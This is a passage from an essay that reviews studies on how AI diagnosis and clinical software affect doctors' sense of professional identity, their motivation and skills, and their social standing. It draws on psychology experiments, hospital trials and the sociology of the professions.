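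On a five-point scale, students scored higher than doctors on fear of losing expert status (3.05 versus 2.38) and fear of losing control over decisions and care (3.25 versus 2.72). When the researchers considered both fears together, only the fear of losing control directly predicted resistance to the system. The fear of losing status was more closely linked to feeling less competent or less worthwhile as a person. This suggests that doctors might accept a system that left them in control but still feel diminished by it.

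The study can't show which specialists feel most threatened. It included only five surgeons and five psychiatrists, and it combined neurologists, pathologists and others into a single group of four.

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a system make it threatening. The 292 participants included 278 students and only 8 doctors. Each read about an imaginary program that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The descriptions varied in whether the program explained its prediction, whether its treatment advice was detailed or vague, and whether it required the user's signature.

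Explanations made people trust the program more. In the main analysis they also made it seem more threatening, perhaps because users could see how much of a doctor's reasoning it could do. But a simpler comparison showed no overall effect on threat, so this result is uncertain. Requiring a signature raised threat slightly, which fits the worry that signing a machine's decisions would give doctors responsibility but little to do. The average threat was low, at 1.9 out of 5, but this isn't evidence that fears had faded since the Sherlock study, because a program that predicts one condition takes over much less of a doctor's work.

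The newest study, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek et al., 2026), surveyed 93 students and 65 clinicians in Germany. Students again felt more threatened by AI. A randomly chosen student would have a higher threat score than a randomly chosen clinician about 69% of the time. Participants expected AI to make diagnosis faster and more accurate, but those who expected greater benefits did not feel significantly less threatened.

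The average threat score was 3.1 out of 5. Of the six statements it covered, people agreed most that doctors would have to keep updating their skills, which hardly threatens anyone's identity. Without that statement, the average falls to about 3.0, the middle of the scale. People were less inclined to agree that doctors' expertise would stop being special.

Students may feel more threatened because they have not yet developed the skills that reassure experienced doctors. If so, their fear should fade as they gain experience. But they also have longer careers ahead, so they have more reason to worry about what machines will be able to do in 20 years, and they may be judging the future better than their teachers. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because they compared different people at one time and didn't follow students into practice. The researchers in the three studies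 also didn't ask people to imagine a machine that diagnosed better than they did and left them only to talk to the patient.

### What doctors say about AI

Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, told the New York Times that AI programs "threaten your identity and your purpose". In Kolata (2026), *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, Chen describes using a chatbot to practise difficult conversations, such as one about whether to give a dying patient a feeding tube. The chatbot is so good at finding ways to talk to patients that Chen feels uncomfortable using it. This matters because many people expect conversation to be the part of the job left for doctors.

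Other doctors in the article are more confident, mostly because of their relationships with patients. Joshua Steinberg, a primary care doctor in New York State, expects to remain "the expert on my patients" however much an AI has read about medicine. Jeffrey Linder, an internist at Northwestern University, would happily give up box-ticking tasks, which didn't draw him to medicine. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, thinks seriously ill patients need someone to look them in the eye. He also argues that a chatbot can't draw the facts of a case out of a patient. This argument is less reassuring now that Google's AMIE has taken histories from patients in Boston, though AMIE still can't test a numb arm with a pin, as Schwamm does.

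A journalist chose these prominent doctors, so their views don't show what most doctors think. Kolata also notes that many doctors who have thought deeply about AI have worked with AI companies, although Chen has not. Doctors who think deeply about AI may be more enthusiastic or more alarmed than those who rarely think about it.

John Erik Pandolfino, a specialist in acid reflux at Northwestern, has built two systems that affect a doctor's work differently. He uses the first to question new patients and send the milder cases to other staff, so he sees fewer people but more of those who need a specialist. That should suit a doctor who enjoys hard cases. The second is meant to help less specialised doctors diagnose and treat hard cases too. Pandolfino says that AI "will make people like me less and less valuable", and he expects to have to find different work once the algorithm works better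 than a human.

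## What happens to workers when their usefulness or their tasks are taken away

Most doctors can only guess how they would feel about working beside a machine that diagnosed better than they did. But psychologists and economists have made other people's work pointless, or taken away some of their tasks, and recorded what those people did next. Most of the participants were students, online workers, refugees or office staff, so applying the results to doctors takes some care.

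### Work that comes to nothing

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 Harvard students to build small Lego figures. Students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each successive one, and could stop whenever they liked. Half saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the pieces to be used again. The students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, and the others built 7.2.

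Skill also had less to do with how much students built when their work came to nothing. Among students whose figures stayed on the desk, those who built fast usually built more (a correlation of 0.84), but in the other group the link was weak (0.25). Some of this is because practice makes people faster, but the groups still differed when the researchers looked only at speed on the first figure. If doctors react the same way, being good at diagnosis would give them less reason to keep doing it.

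In another experiment, ignoring people's work discouraged them almost as much as destroying it. The 104 participants, all MIT students, searched pages of random letters for pairs of the letter "s", again for falling pay. The experimenter looked over and filed one group's pages, and students in that group completed 9.0 pages on average, with almost half continuing until the pay reached zero. A second group, whose pages were put on a pile unread, completed an average of 6.8, and a third group, who watched their pages being shredded, completed 6.3.

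*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) reports a similar experiment with 2,471 people in the United States and India who did small jobs online. Everyone marked cells in the same set of medical images, but the instructions differed.

| What the instructions said | Marked at least one image | Marked five or more | Cells marked very accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are tumour cells, and marking them helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
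| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Nothing about the purpose, and the results will be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Compared with people who knew nothing about the purpose, those who thought they were helping cancer researchers did more work, and those who knew their results would be thrown away were less accurate. The other differences from the uninformed group could be due to chance. The loss of accuracy may have little to do with meaning, since people have little reason to be careful when nobody will check. Those whose results would be thrown away didn't rate the job as significantly less meaningful than the uninformed group did.

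This is still a warning for hospitals that want doctors to check a machine's diagnoses. A doctor who thinks her corrections rarely change anything may check carelessly, which would make her review even less useful.

Adam Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance*, studied people who phoned former students to raise money for a university. Some callers spent a few minutes with a student whose scholarship came from such donations. A month later, these callers were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money. Callers who only read a letter from the student didn't improve in this way. The study was small, so the true effect may well be smaller.

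The callers learned from the student that their own calls had paid for something. Doctors hardly need an introduction to the people they help, since they meet them all day. But when a patient thanks a doctor for a diagnosis that the machine made, the doctor has met someone who benefited, but not from the doctor's diagnostic skill.

### Coming second to a machine

None of these experiments tested the replaceability argument, because no participant learned that a machine would have done the job better. Their results probably also overstate what a doctor would feel, because the dismantled Lego figure was no use to anyone, whereas a patient still gets well whoever makes the diagnosis.

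A recent experiment in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) comes a little closer. In it, 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands judged three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half thought AI marketing software had written them and half thought a marketing professional had. Those who thought it was AI found judging them slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the AI group would rate the task as less meaningful only about 52% of the time.

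Participants could also offer a slogan of their own at the end. Those who thought AI had written the other slogans were 13% less likely to do so, mostly because of the Dutch participants. This might mean that people see less point in contributing when a machine has already done the creative part. But Nikolova and colleagues note that Abel and Johnson's short-story experiment found the opposite pattern. People who thought an AI had written the story typed about 19% more words in a copying task afterwards.

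The participants also had no reason to think the AI was better than they were. They rated the same slogans worse with an AI label than with a human one. They were also giving up only a few minutes of survey work, whereas a doctor has spent ten years learning her skill. The experiment therefore suggests that people don't mind much when a machine does part of a job they have no stake in. We still lack a good experiment on experts who know that a machine outperforms them.

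### The refugee-camp trial

The best evidence that work itself can improve people's lives, apart from the pay, comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees, who had fled Myanmar and could not legally work. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. The first group worked about three days a week for an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. The second was paid 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the third was paid 50 taka for the same survey.

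The job was to walk around the neighbourhood four times a day and record what 15 neighbours were doing by marking a sheet of drawings, which took about two and a half hours a day. On an index that combined depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, people with the job scored 0.21 points higher than those who got almost nothing. People who got the money without the job scored only 0.06 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the job were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than those who got almost nothing, and they did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are hard to fake to please a researcher.

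After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers another week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Between 66% and 70% were willing to work for nothing (the paper's figures vary slightly). Some 55% would rather work unpaid than take 200 taka for answering a short survey, although 200 taka was about as much as the average participant had saved.

Hussam and colleagues also looked at why the job helped. People felt worse the longer it had been since their last day of work, so doing the job seemed to matter as well as having it. They found little evidence that company, a fixed schedule or serving the community explained the benefit. The best-supported explanation is that the job made people feel more valuable to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within the family when they had the job but lower when they got only the money, while women ranked themselves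 higher in both cases.

This is strong evidence that a job can be good for people who have almost nothing else to do. Only 11% of these refugees had worked in the previous month, and 78% showed signs of depression before the trial began. A doctor who retired early on full pay would have savings, friends outside work and many other ways to spend her day, so she would probably lose less.

The trial also compared having a job with having none, while many doctors may instead go from an absorbing job to a duller one. Since a few hours of counting neighbours did so much good, even a much-reduced medical job might be better for a doctor than no job. But we can't tell from the trial how much she would miss her old job.

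### Whether it would work if the worker knew

The refugees in the trial had reason to think their work was useful. The researchers had told them that aid organisations wanted better information about daily life in the camp so that they could provide services. Nobody has repeated the trial with people who know that their sheets will be thrown away. The trial therefore does not show that doctors would benefit from continuing to diagnose once machines do it better.

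The researchers presented the money as payment for answering the weekly survey, but the men who got only money still didn't feel more valuable to their families. So calling a payment "earnings" apparently isn't enough if the person has done very little for it. A doctor who knew that her salary was really a kind of pension might feel much the same.

However, the job's value to the community seemed to do little for the refugees' well-being, which suggests that effort and responsibility alone could be enough. Hussam and colleagues also cite a finding that 94% of people in jobs that sociologists regard as useless or alienating consider their work meaningful. This is weaker support than it seems, because these people presumably disagree with the sociologists, and may have good reason to, since they know more about the job.

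The refugees and these workers could all believe in what they were doing, but a doctor would find that harder. She could read the accuracy studies herself, and hiding the results from her would mean hiding them from her patients too. Even if the pretence made her feel better, it would give her a feeling of meaning but no good reason to find the work worthwhile.

A government that wanted to keep doctors busy could avoid giving them pointless work by paying for services that patients lack. A long home visit to a housebound man may not be the most efficient use of public money, but it does him some good, so the doctor doesn't have to pretend that the work is useful.

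### Robots, chatbots and job satisfaction

Studies of ordinary workplaces have generally found smaller effects than the Lego experiments might suggest. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 European countries. They estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker lowers workers' sense that their work is meaningful by 0.9% and their sense of autonomy by 1%.

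The average industry had 389% more robots per worker in 2020 than in 2005. If the effect grows in proportion, this increase would have lowered workers' sense of meaning by about 3.5%, a modest loss for such a large change. However, the surveys covered people who were still working, so they would miss anyone who had lost a job to a robot and not found another.

Workers with repetitive tasks accounted for all of the loss of autonomy. People who worked with computers lost none, perhaps because they controlled the machine. The loss of meaning, however, was about the same for most kinds of workers. A doctor who directs the software might therefore keep her independence but still find the work less meaningful. These findings concern factory robots, though, and the lifting and welding they do is very different from diagnosis.

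Surveys about AI itself show even less. *When AI Does the Work* cites research that found no general link between job satisfaction and an occupation's exposure to AI, and a Finnish study that found no link between job satisfaction and how much people use AI. In an experiment with professionals, access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect was gone two weeks later. One explanation is that AI hasn't yet changed most jobs much. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI at work, but it accounted for only 5.2% of all working hours.

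How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. According to Penn State, a study of about 270 professionals found that copying and pasting AI answers can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers who play only a passive part in the early creative stages can become less satisfied and produce worse work. Better writers may suffer more from being left out. Similarly, a highly skilled diagnostician may have more to lose than an average one.

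### After the machine has helped

AI could also affect the tasks it leaves to people. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did typical office tasks, such as writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both without it (Fortune, 2025).

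People did better work with the AI. But when they moved on to a task without it, they were less motivated and more bored, according to the researchers' own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. The researchers think this happened because people felt disconnected from work they didn't feel fully in charge of.

If the same thing happened in a clinic, a doctor might be less interested in her patient just after software had told her what was wrong. That would weaken the hope that doctors will diagnose with a machine and then turn happily to the human side of the job. I doubt the effect would be as strong, because a frightened patient is less likely to bore a doctor than a performance review is to bore an office worker. The experiments also measured people's reactions within a short session, so we don't know whether the boredom lasts.

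### Which tasks people would miss

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks from occupations they knew well. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person. AI may therefore take over some of the work that people enjoy most, as well as the drudgery.

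This fits the Norwegian GPs who preferred treating disease to discussing marital crises. But the researchers chose mostly computer tasks, unlike listening to a patient's heart, and they estimated exposure to AI from patents. The workers were also describing their current jobs, and people don't always miss what they expect to miss.

For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people in early 2024, including eight doctors, and asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice. The healthcare workers expected better working hours but a worse social image. Waiters, cooks and other service workers expected no improvement in their hours but a higher social standing, because they thought working with AI would make their jobs look more impressive.

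Ghosh and colleagues attribute the doctors' worry partly to a misconception that AI would handle most of their tasks. That belief looks less mistaken now than it did in 2024. But none of the eight doctors had used AI to treat patients, so they were guessing about both the technology and their own reactions to it.

### Taking away the paperwork

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) points out that people find some tasks in a job much more meaningful than others, which studies of whole occupations overlook. In medicine, the difference between paperwork and judgement is especially large. The German doctors who resented writing sick notes liked diagnosing patients, so software that wrote the notes would affect them very differently from software that made the diagnoses.

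AI note-taking is the clearest case of removing paperwork. The software listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two tools or to their usual way of working. One tool cut note-writing time by about a tenth compared with usual practice, while the other made no clear difference. Measures of burnout improved slightly with both.

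*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller randomised trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. Clinicians were less exhausted and less detached from other people when they used the software. Their sense of professional fulfilment rose, but too little to rule out chance.

Taking away a chore leaves people less tired, but it doesn't add to the part of the job they love. It might eventually do so if clinics let doctors spend the time they save getting to know their patients.

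The clinicians also knew whether they had the software, and people who have just received a helpful new tool may answer more positively for a while. The trials are still good news for doctors, but they have almost no bearing on the worry about diagnosis, because the doctors in them still did all the thinking. They don't show that doctors will be happier the more AI does.

### Taking away the judgement

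There is much less evidence on what happens when software takes over part of a doctor's judgement, and it is more worrying. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. It looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

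If the AI caused the drop, doctors who had got used to it were missing adenomas in about 6 of every 100 patients they examined without it. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so the doctors may have been busier in the later period or examined different kinds of patients without the AI. Experienced doctors also seem unlikely to lose so much skill in a few months, so I suspect part of the drop has another cause. They may have grown less attentive rather than less able, which would be easier to reverse.

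If diagnostic skill fades as quickly as the study suggests, doctors who want to keep it as a source of pride while machines do most of the diagnosing would have to practise deliberately. The study didn't measure whether the doctors enjoyed their work less.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year tracking the skills and feelings of 42 people who worked in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation, at a North American hospital group with five sites. The participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design each patient's treatment plan. The hospital group had just started using software that drafts these plans for staff to review and adjust.

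The software was a success by the usual measures, since planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four possible plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. A senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the software. In an informal test, a couple of staff took longer to make a plan by hand than they used to.

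Early on, staff called the software a "teammate" or an "assistant", but later some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Ehsan and colleagues say they were afraid of keeping their jobs with little of the interesting work left, rather than of losing them. The identity-threat surveys tried to measure the same worry, but these staff had used the software every day for months.

The study can't show how common such feelings are. It had no comparison group without the software, and people who join workshops about AI and their profession may be unusually worried about AI. Most of the evidence for lost skill comes from what staff said about themselves. Their dislike of the new work is also hard to separate from their fear of where it would lead, since the hospital hadn't cut anyone's job or status.

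Some staff found ways to resist. One made at least one plan a week without the software, and a physicist started a weekly bet among colleagues on what the software would propose, with a free coffee for the winner. The researchers also added a display that showed which colleagues had changed the software's plans, and why. Staff said it helped them stay alert and learn from each other. One physicist enjoyed seeing colleagues correct the AI and said, "It also reassures me that I am still needed."

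That reassurance depends on the software making mistakes that people can catch. As it improves, the physicist will have fewer corrections to make, and some of those may make the plan worse. Practising by hand can keep someone skilled however good the software gets, but it takes time that managers may want for something else. When one participant asked for time to practise, an administrator doubted that anyone could win support for the idea while planning was 15% faster.

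## The social standing of doctors

The hospital staff who feared becoming "button-pushers" had kept their jobs and titles. Doctors in that position could still lose the respect of people who have never met them. How much they would lose depends on what the public respects them for, a question sociologists have debated for decades.

### Control, law and knowledge

*The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) reports that the sociologist Eliot Freidson thought control over their own work set doctors apart. Cab drivers also decide a lot for themselves, but only because nobody cares enough to interfere. Doctors have a legal right to judge their own work, and they direct nurses and technicians who have no right to direct them.

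Freidson thought that an occupation gains control over its own work in two steps. It first shows that its work is reliable and valuable, for instance by setting up training, a code of ethics and an association. The state then grants it autonomy, but only if the public believes that its members aim to serve others. He thought it made no difference whether they really did. If he was right, doctors could keep their standing even after the facts that first justified it no longer hold.

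American doctors gained their authority fairly late. States abolished their licensing laws in the 1830s and 1840s, so almost anyone could practise (Weisz, *Medical Authority*, 2019). States began seriously trying to regulate medicine only in the 1870s, and doctors fought bitterly among themselves over the rules, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine*, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *A system at war with itself*, argues that the open market was failing "no one more than the medical profession", which organised to change it. By the 1920s, doctors had won stronger licensing laws and turned hospitals and drug manufacturers from threats into supporters.

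Lobbying contributed to the reforms, but Weisz thinks the growing prestige of science made them possible. Since skill and legal protection rose together, it is hard to tell from this history how well either would support doctors' standing without the other.

Andrew Abbott put more weight on knowledge. His book *The System of Professions* (1988) describes occupations competing for tasks, as psychiatrists and social workers did over the treatment of mental illness. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott argues that an occupation survives by having abstract knowledge, which lets it redefine problems as its own, as medicine did with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. A licence doesn't decide these contests, because other occupations, such as beauticians, can get one too.

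Freidson's and Abbott's theories suggest different futures for doctors. If doctors' standing comes from legal control, as Freidson argues, AI won't affect it much until legislators change the law. If it comes from abstract knowledge, as Abbott argues, it is at risk as soon as other people can get the same knowledge from a machine. Doctors would then compete with nurses who have good software, companies that sell diagnoses, and patients themselves.

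### Haug's prediction

In 1973 the sociologist Marie Haug suggested that doctors might lose their professional status as computers stored more of what doctors knew and the public learned more about medicine. Her "deprofessionalisation" hypothesis contradicted a popular view that nearly every occupation was becoming a profession.

*The Erosion of Professional Authority* (Haug, 1976) draws on interviews with 47 people in Britain and 22 in the Soviet Union, including 26 doctors. Haug found that educated patients in both countries were less willing to take a doctor's word. When Haug asked at a Soviet clinic what would happen when everyone had a university education, the head of the clinic laughed and said that "then all patients will be neurotic". One doctor in the English Midlands preferred poor local people, who were grateful for any help, to middle-class patients, who asked many questions.

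Doctors in both countries also had power that came from controlling access to benefits outside medicine rather than from medical knowledge. German GPs have this kind of power today because they issue sick notes, and many dislike it.

Freidson rejected the prediction. According to Wolinsky, he argued that doctors constantly gain new knowledge to replace what the public has learned, so the knowledge gap between them remains. He also argued that computers could store medical facts, but doctors would decide what to store and would be the ones equipped to interpret it.

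Freidson's answer was a good one when people used computers to look up information, but it is much weaker now that AI systems take a patient's history, interpret it and explain the result. Patients no longer need a doctor's training to use the medical knowledge in these systems, so the knowledge gap between doctors and patients protects doctors less than he expected.

In *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, Haug (1988) called computers the greatest threat to doctors' monopoly of knowledge. By then, patients were openly demanding a say in decisions, and government rules and large organisations had cut into doctors' independence. Haug judged that the evidence favoured the deprofessionalisation hypothesis but wasn't yet strong enough to confirm it, and proposed checking again in about 2009.

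### What the ratings show

By 2009, doctors had kept much of their rank but lost a good deal of trust. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) lists four national studies of occupational prestige by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Doctors scored 93 out of 100 in both 1947 and 1963, just behind Supreme Court justices. They scored 86 in 1989, but on a scale built differently, so the lower number doesn't show a fall. *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes* (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015) reports that 1,001 people each rated 90 occupations for the 2012 study, and doctors again came near the top.

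Confidence in medicine has fallen much further. In the mid-1970s, more than half of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in the people running medicine. The share was about 46% in 1990 and 33% in 2022, according to *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking*, which notes that internet use grew enormously between those years. Better-informed patients may be part of the reason, but Americans also lost confidence in many institutions unrelated to medical knowledge. The survey question is also about the people in charge, and someone who distrusts them may still admire her own doctor.

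In Gallup polls, just over half of Americans rated doctors' honesty and ethics as high or very high in 1976. The figure reached 77% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but was down to 53% by 2024. How much patients knew about medicine can explain little of either the rise or the quick fall.

Haug was mostly right that patients would stop treating a doctor's word as final, but doctors' rank and pay did not fall with their authority. Wolinsky notes that their average income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, an increase even after inflation.

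This is only limited reassurance for doctors, because a patient in 2009 who had read about her illness online still knew far less than her doctor. The 2012 prestige study also came ten years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what happens to doctors' rank when patients have a machine that diagnoses better than doctors do.

### What people think of a doctor who uses AI

Experiments can at least show how AI changes people's opinion of an individual doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults each saw an advertisement for a fictional family doctor and rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and, if so, what the doctor used it for.

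| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings, by between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. Even the largest effect is modest. If a random person who saw no mention of AI were paired with a random person who saw AI mentioned for treatment, there is about a 61% chance that the first would be more willing to book.

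The ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI. People thought less of a doctor even when the doctor used AI only for administration, which does not reduce the doctor's medical skill. They may have disliked an advertisement that promoted AI, or they may have imagined a hurried clinic with little human contact.

Patients who already know their doctor may react differently. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most people said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and many saw using it as a sign that a doctor was keeping up to date. One explained that their opinion was based on personal interaction with the doctor. However, participants may not have wanted to sound prejudiced, and they may be wrong about how they would react.

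Other clinicians judged doctors who use AI much more harshly than the public did. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to judge a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The doctor's clinical skill was rated on average at 5.93 out of 7 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor used it as the main tool for deciding. Based on the published averages, the two ratings with AI are about 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations lower than the rating without it.

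Prejudice may not explain all of this. Choosing a diabetes drug is fairly routine, and a doctor who relied mainly on a chatbot for it in 2024, when the survey ran, might well have been less skilled than average. The clinicians did see some value in AI, rating its usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, and at 4.96 if a hospital had customised it. Yang and colleagues suggest that observers give the tool credit that would otherwise go to the doctor. Clinicians' opinions of a doctor also matter to patients, who often can't judge a doctor's skill themselves and depend on other clinicians to refer them to a good one.

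Office workers face a similar penalty. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), 1,203 people judged employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. In a separate hiring experiment with 1,746 people, those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), software engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI.

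Using AI can also make someone seem less caring. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people criticized others far more for using AI on social tasks than on technical ones such as writing code. A doctor might therefore lose more respect for using AI to write a condolence letter than for using it to read a scan.

These experiments mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't. If every doctor used it, no individual would look worse than the others for doing so, just as nobody thinks less of a doctor for ordering an X-ray. The hiring result suggests that the penalty will fade as more people use AI themselves. But doctors as a group could still lose standing relative to other occupations if the public thought AI did the difficult part, and none of the experiments measured that.

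### The lost aura

In *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, a 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos argues that AI is destroying doctors' "aura". He takes the word from the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who used it in the 1930s for the quality that an original painting has and a photograph of it lacks. Lantos explains that medical expertise once seemed inseparable from the person who had it in the same way. Hospitals, guidelines and electronic records had been weakening doctors' aura for two centuries. AI goes further because it can counsel patients and express concern, and because anyone can use it on a phone without going through a hospital.

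Lantos (2026), in *After the Aura*, argues against trying to get the aura back because it "was never the value". On this view, doctors' value has always been in helping frightened people make uncertain decisions, rather than in supplying information, and they will continue to help by interpreting the machine's results. Lantos points out that people also worried about the stethoscope and the X-ray, and each time the doctor's role changed but survived.

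This comparison isn't very reassuring, because AI, unlike a stethoscope, can talk to the patient. Lantos made this point in a talk at Oxford, describing being treated for a heart problem and finding chatbots better than the doctors at understanding what was going on. Lantos predicted that AI will become "both the brains and the heart" of medicine while doctors insert the stents. If that is right, doctors would keep the respect people have for manual skill but lose the role of interpreter that *After the Aura* gives them.

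Other writers think doctors' authority helped patients directly. The historian Edward Shorter, cited by Haug, regretted its decline because patients who firmly believed in their doctor benefited from a placebo effect. Reis and colleagues note that trust in practitioners is closely linked to how well patients say their treatment has worked. But feeling better may lead patients to trust their doctor more, and patients can feel better without recovering.

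Even if authority helps, doctors may not need to be the ones who have it. Patients could come to believe just as firmly in a machine with an excellent record. If the benefit depended on patients overestimating what doctors know, keeping it would mean hiding the machine's results from them. It would be hard to defend misleading patients for the sake of a placebo effect.

Still, Lantos's interpreter needs some authority too. A doctor won't steady a frightened man deciding whether to have a risky operation if he doesn't respect the doctor's judgement. He needs to trust the doctor's honesty and sense, but he doesn't have to believe the doctor knows more medicine than the software.

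Patients also need the doctor's time. In 2026, *JAMA* published a reply to the idea that AI makes doctors obsolete, with Canio Martinelli as lead author. According to ITEdgeNews' *AI in medicine is not the end of doctors*, Martinelli reads AI's high scores for empathy as a warning about what has happened in health systems, not as proof that machines have compassion. A co-author, Giordano, adds that recent technologies have served volume and productivity and left less time for patients. If AI does the same, doctors will have little chance to earn respect as interpreters.

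### Whether listening would earn the same respect

People may also respect diagnosis less once machines do it. The philosophers Bas de Boer and Olya Kudina, as reported by Ranisch and Salloch, argue that a medical task can seem less important when people delegate it to a machine, because it comes to look technically trivial. Something like this happened to long division after pocket calculators were introduced. A diagnosis would matter to patients as much as ever, but a person who could make one might no longer impress them.

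Doctors could then try to earn respect for comforting and listening to patients. The sociologist Allison Pugh calls such work "connective labour" in *The Last Human Job* (2024). It means understanding another person's feelings, and showing that person they are understood, to achieve something together. Pugh studied therapists, teachers, chaplains and doctors, among others, and argues that this work takes skill but employers often fail to notice it or make room for it.

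People who already do a lot of this work earn much less than doctors, which is not encouraging for doctors' standing. In 2024 the median American doctor earned at least $239,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the median registered nurse earned $93,600 and the median home health or personal care aide $34,900. The public can evidently trust one occupation more than another and still rank it lower in prestige. Nurses scored 66 in the 1989 study, 20 points below doctors, yet 76% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high in 2024, compared with 53% for doctors.

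Doctors may have higher standing than nurses and aides for reasons other than a low regard for care. They train for much longer and carry more responsibility, and fewer people can qualify. Most nurses and aides are also women, and people may undervalue the work for that reason. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2002) accounted for some of these differences and found that caring jobs still paid less than other jobs held by workers with similar education and experience. So a doctor whose work became mainly comforting patients would probably lose some pay and prestige, though perhaps not fall to a nurse's level if she still needed long training.

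Comforting patients might gain prestige if it became the scarcest part of medical care, though demand from status-seeking customers would do little for the standing of an ordinary family doctor. Comfort could also lose value, as diagnosis could, if machines can provide it. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that people may think less of professionals who offer a caring relationship if machines can simulate one.

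Doctors disagree about which parts of their work to protect. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, a sociological study presented in 2026, draws on interviews with 72 physicians about which tasks they hoped AI would take over. Some wanted to protect analytical work such as diagnosis, while others wanted to protect providing care. Within each group, some wanted to do the work personally and others were content to oversee AI doing it.

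| | Do the work personally | Oversee the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Protect analytical work | Diagnose with AI's help | Check AI's diagnoses |
| Protect care | Leave analysis to AI and spend time with patients | Let AI do the analysis so that care reaches more people |

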